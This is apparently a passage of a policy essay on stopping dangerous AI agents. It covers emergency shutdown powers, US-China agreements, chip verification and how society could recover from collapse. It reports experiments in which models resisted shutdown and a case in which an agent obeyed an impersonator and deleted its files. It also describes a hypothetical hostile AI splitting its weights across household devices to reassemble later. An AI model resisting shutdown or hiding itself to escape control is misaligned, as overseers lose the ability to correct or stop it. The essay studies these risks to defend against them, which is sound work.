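A bank's agent might run on a cloud company's servers and use a model from an AI developer. If the developer stops the model, payments the agent has already ordered may still go through. If the bank shuts down the agent's program, somebody may start it again elsewhere, and the model remains available to every other customer. Cutting the power could destroy the records needed to find out what the agent did. None of the 40 instruments covers the servers, chips or electricity supply, or provides for a stop in several places at once.

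Perez proposes that whoever controls each part of an AI agent be required to maintain a way to stop that part, and that these parties agree on a joint plan before the agent goes into use. A public agency would also have emergency power over cloud providers, model-hosting services and the gateways that connect agents to their tools. The agency could use this power against agents whose developers could not or would not stop them, at least in countries that had passed such a law.

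Voluntary cooperation has worked before, but it is fragile. When a program called Conficker began spreading between computers in 2008, security companies and the organisations that manage internet addresses worked together to contain it. One participant later said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

Telling a model to accept shutdown is not a reliable safeguard. In experiments that Perez cites, most models were more likely to resist shutdown when this instruction was part of their standing instructions, which rank above a user's requests. The situations in such experiments are artificial, and models resisted much less often in a test with realistic situations.

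Agents can also obey too readily. In one case, a stranger changed their display name to that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. It did so, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. If an emergency channel doesn't reliably check who is giving the order, attackers could use it to switch off the systems that defend a hospital or a power grid.

People can also gain time by delaying when some actions take effect. For example, if banks held an agent's unusually large transfers for an hour, staff could stop the agent and then cancel the transfers. Perez would limit such delays to actions whose potential harm justifies them and make exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

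### Acting too late and acting wrongly

Emergency powers must allow regulators to act on incomplete evidence, because conclusive proof may arrive only with the disaster. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 on preliminary evidence after two fatal crashes. But a regulator that acts on weak evidence will sometimes stop a system unnecessarily, and millions of people may depend on that system.

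Short orders make this easier to manage. Suppose keeping a model offline costs $50 million a day, repairing it takes 19 days, and a real danger would cause $10 billion of damage if the model stayed in use. An official who must choose at once between a 19-day shutdown and doing nothing should order the shutdown only if the alarm is more than 9.5 per cent likely to be real.

Suppose that experts can establish within a day whether the danger is real. The official can order a one-day pause and extend it only if they confirm the danger. The pause is then worthwhile if the chance of real danger is above about 0.55 per cent, so the official can act on much weaker evidence. This requires experts who can test the claim quickly and whom both sides trust. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, identifies the lack of such a process as the real failure in June.

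The power to stop AI also gives officials power over the people and companies that depend on it. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts that in February the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to relax contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the two were still in court when the June order arrived. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. This does not prove that officials acted out of spite, but because the letter was secret and gave no specific reasons, outsiders could not rule it out.

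An emergency authority to shut down AI would be more dangerous in a country whose leaders wanted to stay in power permanently. Boaz Barak's proposal to give strong AI systems to courts, journalists and citizens would offer little protection if one official could switch them all off. A few people could then use the authority to dominate everyone else, even though it was meant to keep humanity in control of AI.

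Perez's safeguards would reduce this risk without preventing quick action. Each order would name the activity to be stopped, give reasons, and state the conditions for restarting. It would expire after a short period unless officials showed again that it was necessary, and those affected could ask for a prompt review. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and would get a decision within five days, but the order would remain in force meanwhile. This seems a reasonable balance for a serious threat, provided an independent court can examine the case soon afterwards.

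Even when the rules are good, people may not use them in time. Airline pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3 per cent of cases. Officials facing an angry company and an uncertain threat might hesitate too, so they need practice in ordering a stop as well as the authority to do it.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends "stand-down drills", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and checks that they have lost access and stopped acting. The organisation should test the agents together, since they may be able to do things as a group that they cannot do alone. Governments could run a similar drill by sending a mock report to their own address for company reports and measuring how long it takes to reach someone who can order a stop. In Australia, such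 a test might have exposed the neglected inbox before OpenAI's email arrived.

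## Whether international agreement must come before the event

An official can usually stop an AI system in only one country. Australia could not have switched off the agent that broke into its Medicare portal, because OpenAI, an American company, was running it. Some people conclude that governments must agree before a disaster on how to handle dangerous AI. thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that without groundwork laid in advance, countries will either be unable to coordinate or have to do so by much worse means.

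The argument has three premises:

1. A severe AI failure, or the effort to contain it, crosses borders.
2. No state will hold back for long if its rivals do not.
3. Agreement, and the means of verifying it, take longer to build than an unfolding event allows.

If all three are true, an agreement has to exist before the event to help. This argument is much stronger for agreements to limit AI development than for agreements to warn and help one another in an emergency. Limits require countries to give up something valuable while trusting rivals to do the same, whereas promising emergency help involves little sacrifice.

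### Failures that cross borders

The Medicare breach crossed a border without doing much harm, but a worse failure could involve many countries at once. Gruetzemacher expects that if a system entrenches itself, it will do so globally, so containing it would require either international coordination or violating other nations' sovereignty. A government that attacked foreign data centres to remove a rogue system might start a war.

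Containment fails if any one country fails to remove a hostile agent in time. Suppose copies of the agent are running in five countries, and each country has an independent 80 per cent chance of removing its copies in time. The chance that all five succeed is only 33 per cent. If sharing evidence and tools raised each country's chance to 95 per cent, the chance that all five succeed would rise to 77 per cent.

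Some failures can be handled without an international agreement. Hugging Face contained the July intrusion on its own servers, and the coalition that fought the Conficker worm in 2008 operated without a treaty. Informal cooperation works when nobody has a reason to refuse. It is less likely to work if a government suspects that a warning is a trick, or hopes to keep the escaped system for itself.

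### Whether states would hold back alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. States may be in the same position, depending on how dangerous they think racing is. The table shows made-up values for how good each outcome is for one state.

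| What the state believes | Both hold back | It holds back alone | It races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing alone brings victory | 10 | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Racing alone risks disaster for everyone | 10 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

In the first row, the state gains by racing whatever its rival does. Verifying that the rival is complying would not change this, so an agreement would also need penalties. In the second row, the state prefers to hold back if it is more than 43 per cent confident that its rival will too. Verification could then be enough, because it provides that confidence.

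The US government mostly talks as though it were in the first row. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). After meeting President Xi Jinping in September, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

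Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a lead in AI would be so decisive. Military domination also depends on factories, energy, alliances and logistics, so a slightly better model is not enough to produce it. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, there would be little reason to assume that the leading country still controlled it. A government that accepted this last point would move to the second row.

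States' beliefs about their rivals matter as much as the values. Some people oppose working for a moratorium because they think one is impossible. Häggström dismisses this view as fatalistic and self-fulfilling. The belief does fulfil itself in the second row, where two states that are each convinced the other will race will both race, although neither wants to.

Companies have paused or delayed work on their own for short periods. OpenAI paused model training after the July intrusion, and in June it had delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, though under protest, according to Perez. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called this delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more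 than a few months apart.

Governments have sometimes agreed on limits before a disaster. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, partly because they seemed to have little military use, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 without a biological catastrophe to prompt it. But the convention had no system of inspection, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. The second premise is therefore roughly right about technologies that states consider decisive, but weaker where they see little advantage in racing.

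### Agreements that followed shocks

The third premise conflicts with a common view that governments agree only after a scare. The table gives three examples.

| Shock | Agreement | Time between them | Earlier groundwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Washington–Moscow hotline, signed June 20, 1963 | 8 months | Both sides had raised faster communication at disarmament talks in 1962 |
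| Chernobyl, April 26, 1986 | Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted September 26, 1986 | 5 months | An international agency since 1957, and voluntary reporting guidelines since 1985 |
| COVID-19, declared a pandemic March 11, 2020 | WHO Pandemic Agreement, adopted May 20, 2025 | 5 years and 2 months | Binding health regulations, last overhauled in 2005 |

The two quick agreements were narrow. The hotline was a teleprinter link, and the 1986 convention required states to report accidents that might send radioactive material across a border. Neither limited what a country could build. A convention on the safety of nuclear power stations took until 1994. The Pandemic Agreement dealt with money, vaccines and access to pathogen samples, but its negotiators postponed the hardest part, an annex on sharing samples and the benefits from them.

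Groundwork also helped the diplomats who met in Vienna in the summer of 1986. They had an agency to host them and guidelines that already described what a state should report, so they mostly had to turn advice into an obligation. AI has no such agency. But groundwork doesn't guarantee speed. The pandemic negotiators had decades of international health law to build on and still needed years.

The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted less than five days. If AI failures move at anything like that speed, governments will not be able to negotiate a treaty during a failure, even if the talks took only five months.

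Governments can sometimes improvise a deal, though. The most dangerous part of the Cuban crisis lasted 13 days and ended with a bargain struck through letters and private meetings. Communication was so slow that American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba. In return, the United States promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to withdraw missiles from Turkey. Fidel Castro refused to let inspectors into Cuba, so American aircraft photographed the missile sites being dismantled and the missiles on the decks of departing ships.

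That bargain worked because the United States already had a way to check it. Missiles are large, and the country had spent years learning to photograph them from the air. Aerial photographs can't show whether a country has deleted its copies of an AI model. Leaders facing a rogue AI might agree within days on what each should do, then be unable to tell whether the other had done it.

These examples also leave out the shocks that led to no new agreement. A shock leads to agreement only if governments can find out what happened and admit it. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors.

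Every agreement reached after a disaster depended on there being surviving negotiators and governments for them to represent, so the historical record excludes the worst cases. If half of all severe AI failures were unrecoverable, later diplomats would know only about the other half, and might conclude that there is always time to negotiate afterwards. Past agreements show that people can learn from disasters they survive, but not how likely a first AI catastrophe is to be survivable.

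### What verification would need

Limits on AI are easiest to check through the specialised chips that large models need. A few companies design and manufacture nearly all of the most advanced ones, and big data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) lists ten ways to check compliance. A country could use some of them, such as satellite images and customs records, without its rival's permission. Others need access to data centres and chip factories, or changes to the chips.

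Tracking starts with a register of who owns each chip. To check where a chip is, a trusted server can send it a message and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of the server. If a chip that is supposed to be in Singapore takes 60 milliseconds to reply to a server there, an inspector should visit to check that it is still there.

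Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is being used for. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposes that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are working on, so that inspectors can later check whether it matches the training the owner declared. Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the chips. If a data centre with 100,000 chips secretly used 1,000 of them for forbidden training, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But inspectors can sample only registered chips, so they would miss a secret data centre.

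Inspectors would also have to avoid learning commercial and military secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches to verification, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. It concludes that states could eventually combine these into a reliable system, but that many of the technologies have yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

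Published estimates of how long this would take range from months to years. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have location verification within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Aarne, Fist and Withers's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) estimates that security features that could withstand a determined government would take several years to develop.

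The new chips then have to replace old ones. If a secure chip takes three years to develop and data centres replace a fifth of their chips each year, only 40 per cent of chips will have the feature five years after development begins. The share would rise faster if the total number of chips grew, and externally attached devices could cover older chips sooner. By the earlier section's reasoning about being ready in time, location checks may well be ready before a serious event, but secure chips may not be.

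Verification could also become harder during the wait. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 27,000 chips to train today would need only 1,000 after three years, few enough to fit in an ordinary warehouse.

The monitoring of nuclear tests is an encouraging precedent. An international group of scientists began designing a network to detect underground explosions in 1976, 20 years before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature. They ran worldwide trials while politicians were still far from agreement, so much of the technical work was done by the time the politicians were ready. The treaty has never entered into force because several countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it, but the network operates anyway and has detected all of North Korea's announced tests.

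### Proposals to slow AI down

Building such tools in advance gained support in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes this as a request for tools to use if slowing down ever becomes necessary. The employees did not ask for a slowdown yet, so they accept the third premise without requiring governments to settle the second.

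By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to slow AI development immediately. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, although compliance would be hard to verify. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spend it on alignment.

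*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned these ideas into an outline for American law. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but proposes limiting how fast AI systems can build their successors. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to develop the next one. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor and would let a qualified agency extend the wait. Anthropic already follows a 14-day version that exempts safety research.

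Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. Some critics think it is far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who is working with Senator Bernie Sanders on a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, keep any cluster more powerful than 16 advanced H100 chips in monitored facilities, and restrict research that would make superintelligence easier to build. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 16 such chips would need about five years to perform 10^24 calculations, so small unmonitored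 clusters could not easily exceed the training limit.

Today's frontier models use far more computing than the draft would allow, so it would stop their successors altogether. MIRI accepts that the political will for this does not exist. The draft is still useful because it shows which details negotiators would have to settle and gives them a text to argue over.

### Talks between governments

The UN Security Council discussed AI on September 23. It is unlikely to agree on binding limits, since the United States and China can each veto a resolution. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). Even quick adoption by the G20 may be too late if Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents proves right.

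The most important talks are between Washington and Beijing. In September, Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on AI, which the US government now calls "super intelligence", and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Before their next meeting, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

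Progress since then has been hard to measure. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that Bessent's remarks on November 10 did not make clear whether the channel was working. The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to China's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for cooperation against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The next day, Bessent said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

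VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting contains that agreement. An unwritten promise that doesn't define "major" gives neither side much to check. Trump's position is also unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a report that Trump said both leaders want regulations, yet at the same summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

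An incident channel would be valuable even without any limits on AI. If the victim of the July intrusion had been a Chinese power company, a trusted channel might have kept Beijing from assuming the intrusion was a deliberate attack. But until OpenAI recognised the agents as its own, American officials could not have told Beijing who was running them. They could only have offered to help find out, and the offer would have helped only if Beijing believed it.

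That is a reason to use the channel before an emergency. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) urge this in *Before the first AI crisis*, writing that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". Washington and Moscow built this habit by sending test messages over their hotline every hour. The United States and China could begin by reporting minor incidents to each other, which would show how quickly a message reaches someone who understands it.

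### Objections to an agreement

Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The charge is that leading companies want rules they can afford and smaller rivals cannot. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, says Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who would control it.

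Trump makes the opposite complaint. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes him as saying that the proposed regulation, if strongly implemented, would drive the industry's leaders "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Either fear could be justified, depending on the rule. Costly paperwork for every developer would protect big companies, while a waiting period that applies only to the most capable models would mainly delay the companies asking for it. Those companies' motives are a reason to have somebody else write the details, but they aren't evidence that a limit is unnecessary.

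Competition law is another obstacle. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The suit threatens agreements between companies much more than agreements between governments, because companies that slow down to obey a law are not conspiring. It therefore strengthens the case for governments to set the limits.

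The fear of falling behind is harder to answer. Amodei puts the lead of American companies over Chinese ones at rarely more than six to 12 months, while Trump puts it at a year or more. Suppose the lead is nine months, American companies produce two new generations of models a year, and each generation requires a wait of 60 to 90 days. If the companies lost all of that time and China lost none, the lead would disappear in about 18 to 27 months. The real loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. A country that is ahead can therefore slow down alone for a while without losing its lead, but not indefinitely.

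Some people conclude that action by a few firms or states would be enough. Anthropic argues in its scenarios for 2028 that the United States should defend its advantage in computing power, and that successful engagement with China on safety is most likely if it does. Amodei's plan therefore combines coordination with tighter controls on chips, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. Because few companies make the most advanced chips, a small group of countries could slow other countries for some time.

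But China may be less willing to cooperate on those terms. Its state-run Global Times called the September essay a "Cold War manual", according to Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026), and in November the Chinese government objected to new American limits on remote access to chips. The controls could also make verification harder. Bessent says China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own. Foreigners will find it harder to count chips made in Chinese factories than imported ones.

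Action by a few countries can thus gain time, but it can't replace an agreement that includes China. Fudan University reaches a similar conclusion in its account of a pause that Anthropic had proposed. It argues that a company that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer, so the leading laboratories in the United States and China would have to pause under the same conditions, with effective verification.

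### Preparing now and signing later

Governments that will not sign limits today could still draft the text and build the means of verification, then sign after a shock changes their minds. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends a similar approach, in which states would develop ways to check hardware without exposing secrets and set up an incomplete verification system whose gaps they could close quickly once the political will appeared.

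A made-up example with ten equally likely first shocks shows how much this could help. Three of the shocks are unrecoverable. The other seven would each be followed by a second, unrecoverable failure, after one year in five cases and after five years in two. The example assumes that an agreement always prevents the second failure if it is ready in time, and that an agreement already in force would also have prevented the first shock.

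| When governments act | Time needed after the shock | Shocks out of ten in which the agreement helps |
|---|---|---|
| They start from nothing after the shock | 3 years | 2 |
| They prepare now and sign after the shock | 6 months | 7 |
| They sign before the shock | None | 10 |

Signing an agreement before the event is best, but it may not happen. If there is a 20 per cent chance that it does, governments that rely on it and prepare nothing else get a useful agreement in an average of 3.6 of the ten cases, compared with 7.6 if they also prepare a fallback. These numbers are invented, but preparation would be worthwhile under many others, because most of the work is the same whether governments sign early or late.

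Waiting for a shock is also risky. If an attack seems to come from a rival, the two governments may trust each other less just when they need to sign an agreement. Governments might also mistake a minor failure for the whole problem and agree on the wrong limits. A later section discusses how the public would react.

Governments could sign a conditional agreement now, with limits that take effect only after an event defined in advance, such as an AI system copying itself across several countries and resisting removal. This would avoid some of the difficulty of negotiating after the event, because no one would yet know which country would suffer or be at fault. Governments might still disagree about whether the event had occurred, so they would need to choose in advance who decides.

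Some of the work cannot wait even under this plan. Two governments can sign a prepared text in a week, but they can't trace millions of chips if nobody recorded their sale. They also can't learn during an attack whom to call in the other capital. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that people still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war, and that this "homework" should be done before they suffer terrible consequences. Chip registers, trial inspections and a tested incident channel would also cost little compared with a catastrophe, and none of them requires either country to slow down first.

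## Whether society could keep going and rebuild

Even a prompt, well-coordinated stop could leave people without electricity, deliveries or a working government. Their recovery would depend on how many survived and what they had left. Researchers have studied recovery mainly for nuclear wars and pandemics. Most think humanity would probably survive even an extreme collapse, but AI weakens some of their reasons for thinking so.

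### Whether survivors could feed themselves

Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher funded by the Forethought Foundation, examined whether a collapse of civilisation would lead fairly directly to human extinction. Collapse here means nearly all the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, power and government, fail for more than six months. The table gives Rodriguez's three cases.

| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within about a generation |
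|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure and a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same or worse, perhaps with biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

In the mildest case, survivors would first live on food from shops and warehouses, which might last them between one and ten years. They would have to learn to farm, fish or hunt in that time, and many might fail. The members of the Franklin expedition were fit and well supplied when they became stranded in the Arctic, yet they died in a region where the Inuit had lived for thousands of years. But probably 1 to 2 billion people today are subsistence farmers, who already know how to grow their own food. Even if only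 a tenth of the surviving farmers still had the land and tools they needed, that would be more than 50 million people.

The risk of extinction also depends on how widely the survivors are scattered. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that they all die out is about one in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same odds for each group, that chance would be 45 per cent, although Rodriguez doubts that such large groups would be so likely to fail. A single surviving group might be enough, since Rodriguez puts the smallest viable population at between 100 and 1,000 people.

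These figures depend heavily on the groups' risks being independent. If there were also a 5 per cent chance of an event that killed every group, the risk of extinction would be at least 5 per cent however many groups there were. A hostile AI system might reach every group at once, unlike a drought or a local war.

Experts disagree about how easily civilisation would collapse. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a guide to rebuilding called *The Knowledge*, thinks losing half the population would probably cause a collapse, because modern economies are so interconnected. Rodriguez expects 4 billion survivors could keep critical systems running in at least some regions.

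Those regions could then help the others. A Happier World, a video channel that summarises William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, gives the example of Hiroshima. Within days of the atomic bombing in 1945, the city had working water pumps and limited rail service, and its population recovered within a decade. But Hiroshima could get help from the rest of Japan, whereas a global catastrophe might leave no intact region to provide it.

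### From farming back to industry

Ord counts a collapse as an existential catastrophe if civilisation can never recover from it, so survivors would have to rebuild as well as feed themselves. According to A Happier World, they would probably rebuild even if 99 per cent of humanity died. The remaining 80 million people would have tools, buildings and libraries, and would probably include some engineers and chemists. Returning to today's level might take them centuries.

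*How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn, 2024) gives a much longer estimate of about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. It is longer largely because it starts from hunter-gatherers, allowing about 2,000 years to establish farming, 2,500 to reach a society like medieval England, and 500 to industrialise. Survivors who still had seeds, ploughs and books could skip much of this.

Jehn's figure also assumes good conditions, including a climate that suits farming, and that each step eventually happens. Complex farming societies arose independently in several parts of the world, so Jehn thinks survivors who could farm would probably build them again. Industrialisation is less certain because it arguably began only once, in Britain, and spread from there.

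People have already burned much of the coal that is easy to reach. A Happier World warns that 80 million survivors would find it extremely hard to industrialise without it, and gives this as an extra reason to close coal power stations. Jehn points out that metals might be easier to obtain than they were the first time, because survivors could melt down refined metal from the ruins.

Knowledge could save even more time. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80 to 25 per cent in 50 years by using methods that other countries had already developed. Jehn doubts that survivors could move so fast, since there would be no industrial country to learn from. They could still learn from books and abandoned machines, provided the instructions were not stored only on servers that had lost power.

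*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates ten possible futures over 1,000 years. In the model, a civilisation uses up resources each year and collapses when they run out or a random hazard strikes. After a dormant period, it starts again with a fraction of its original resources.

In one of these futures, society begins with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It is dormant for 100 years, restarts with 60 units, and collapses again after 24 years. If this pattern continues, society is active for about 38 per cent of the millennium. That share would rise to 48 per cent if it restarted with 120 units each time, or to 62 per cent if it instead halved its consumption from the beginning.

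Across their scenarios, Blanco and colleagues found that consumption and the fraction recovered generally had the most influence. This result partly follows from how they built the model, and they chose most of the numbers by judgement. They describe the society in this example as "low-impact", but it has the fastest consumption of all ten. The simulation is better evidence that a poor recovery can lead to another collapse than of how long either would last.

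In the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, Haydn Belfield considers extinction after a collapse and permanent collapse both unlikely, though not impossible. He thinks it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world. For example, a warlord who held the last working power station might restore industry quickly but never let anyone else share in decisions. The recovery would be only partial, because people would have a working civilisation but no control over its direction.

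### What AI changes

Most arguments for recovery assume that the cause of the collapse is gone, but a hostile AI system might remain. Gruetzemacher describes how such a system could prepare for its own return. Before people contained it, it could divide its weights among many household devices and leave behind a small program that would monitor the news and reassemble the system after reports that people were lifting restrictions. The system could then use what it had learned from its first attempt. It might run very slowly on such devices, but it could still threaten many groups of survivors at once.

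A hidden AI system would find it harder to reach groups without computers, but those groups would also find it harder to trade and share knowledge. If engineers could run the power stations without computer networks, officials could restore electricity first and leave the networks disconnected. This would bring back lights and water pumps while making it harder for the system to spread.

Dependence on AI can also make rebuilding harder after the AI has stopped working. If engineers had delegated their work to AI for 20 years, they might resemble Franklin's crew, healthy and well equipped but without the skills they needed. Chin and colleagues point out that if AI disrupts something people need, such as the food supply, people can lose control of it even if no AI system gains control. Subsistence farmers would lose the least, so dependence on AI threatens the rebuilding of industry more than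 humanity's survival.

Sienicki and Sienicki warn that recovery plans may depend on the infrastructure they are supposed to replace. Suppose engineers coordinating by mobile phone need 24 hours to restart a power grid, but the batteries in the phone masts last only eight hours. Each part of the plan might pass its own test, but the whole plan would fail unless the engineers had radios.

But AI could make rebuilding much faster. An open-weight model on a solar-powered laptop could answer questions that a book could not, such as how to repair a particular pump with the parts available. This would give survivors some of the help that China got from industrial countries. Laptops wear out, though, and survivors could not make new chips for a long time, so they would need to write down the most useful answers while the laptops still worked.

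Survivors of a catastrophe caused by AI would have good reason to distrust AI. A government could prepare for this by testing several unrelated models and storing them offline. If one model caused the disaster, survivors could use another that was less likely to share its faults.

### Two kinds of resilience

Gruetzemacher distinguishes two kinds of resilience to AI disasters. One lowers the chance that people will be unable to regain control of an AI system, and the other limits the harm from shutting down infrastructure to contain it.

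For the first kind, experts would list every condition that must hold for people to regain control after an AI system escapes. Engineers would then make those conditions as hard as possible to break. One condition might be that people can shut down a power station by hand and that restarting it requires two authorised people on site. An AI system could not get around this by hacking alone. It would have to deceive or persuade people, which might fail or reveal what it was doing. Closing off enough of the easier routes could turn an "impossible" case into an "extremely costly" one.

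Experts could never be sure their list was complete, and a much more intelligent system might find a route they had missed. Gruetzemacher expects the work to need continual updating and does not know which organisation could manage it. Many of the measures would also do little unless most countries adopted them.

The second kind of resilience consists of preparations such as food reserves and backup power. They save lives during a shutdown and make officials more willing to order one, because weaker evidence can justify a less deadly shutdown. Gruetzemacher's priorities are food, medicine and power, including gas supplies in countries with cold winters. Food may be the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, though Gruetzemacher says no state has acted on their findings.

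Both kinds might also deter a hostile system, because they would make a takeover harder to plan and officials' threat to shut down infrastructure more believable. Deterrence would not prevent accidents, and a system that expected its developers to replace it soon might attempt a takeover anyway.

Gruetzemacher considers resilience more politically achievable than slowing AI development. That is plausible for measures such as food reserves and backup power, which would also help after a solar storm or an ordinary cyberattack. It is less clear for measures that would require many countries to rebuild equipment against an attacker that does not yet exist.

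### Running essential services without AI

Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities have a legal duty to maintain a minimum level of essential service when AI is unavailable. The rules for each sector would define that minimum. A hospital might have to assess and prioritise patients, a bank to authorise payments, and a water company to keep supplying water. Existing American rules for these sectors cover emergency operations and system recovery, but Perez found none that requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI.

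People have already used similar fallbacks during cyberattacks. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over distributors' computers. Crews went to the substations and restored the supply by hand within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them.

Ireland's health service fared worse in May 2021, when criminals encrypted its computers. Staff went back to pen and paper and kept emergency care going, but hospitals cancelled many appointments and the service took about four months to restore its systems. A hospital can therefore meet a minimum standard without computers, at least for a while, but patients get worse care. Neither attack shows how well people would manage if every utility and hospital in a country failed at once and none could borrow staff from its neighbours.

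Keeping the necessary skills need not be very expensive. If a water company serving 1 million people employed 20 extra operators who could run its pumps by hand, at $100,000 each a year, it would spend $2 a year per person served. The company would also have to keep the manual valves and let the operators practise, which is harder to justify in a budget when the automatic system works well.

Switzerland requires companies to hold stocks of essential goods, including medicines and three to four months' supply of many staple foods, at a cost of roughly 10 to 15 Swiss francs per resident a year. Companies have to replace the medicines before they expire. Reserves can be vulnerable to the same failures as the services they support. Insulin, for example, has to be kept cold, so a store of it needs its own backup power.

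Perez recommends that institutions keep offline copies of essential records and regularly test whether they can restore them. Individuals would have a right to keep copies of their critical medical and financial records where no AI agent could reach them. With such copies, a bank that lost its systems could still establish what its customers owned. Perez also recommends a fallback plan for the authority that orders AI systems to stop, so that the authority does not depend on a system it may have to shut down.

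### Absorbing a small shock

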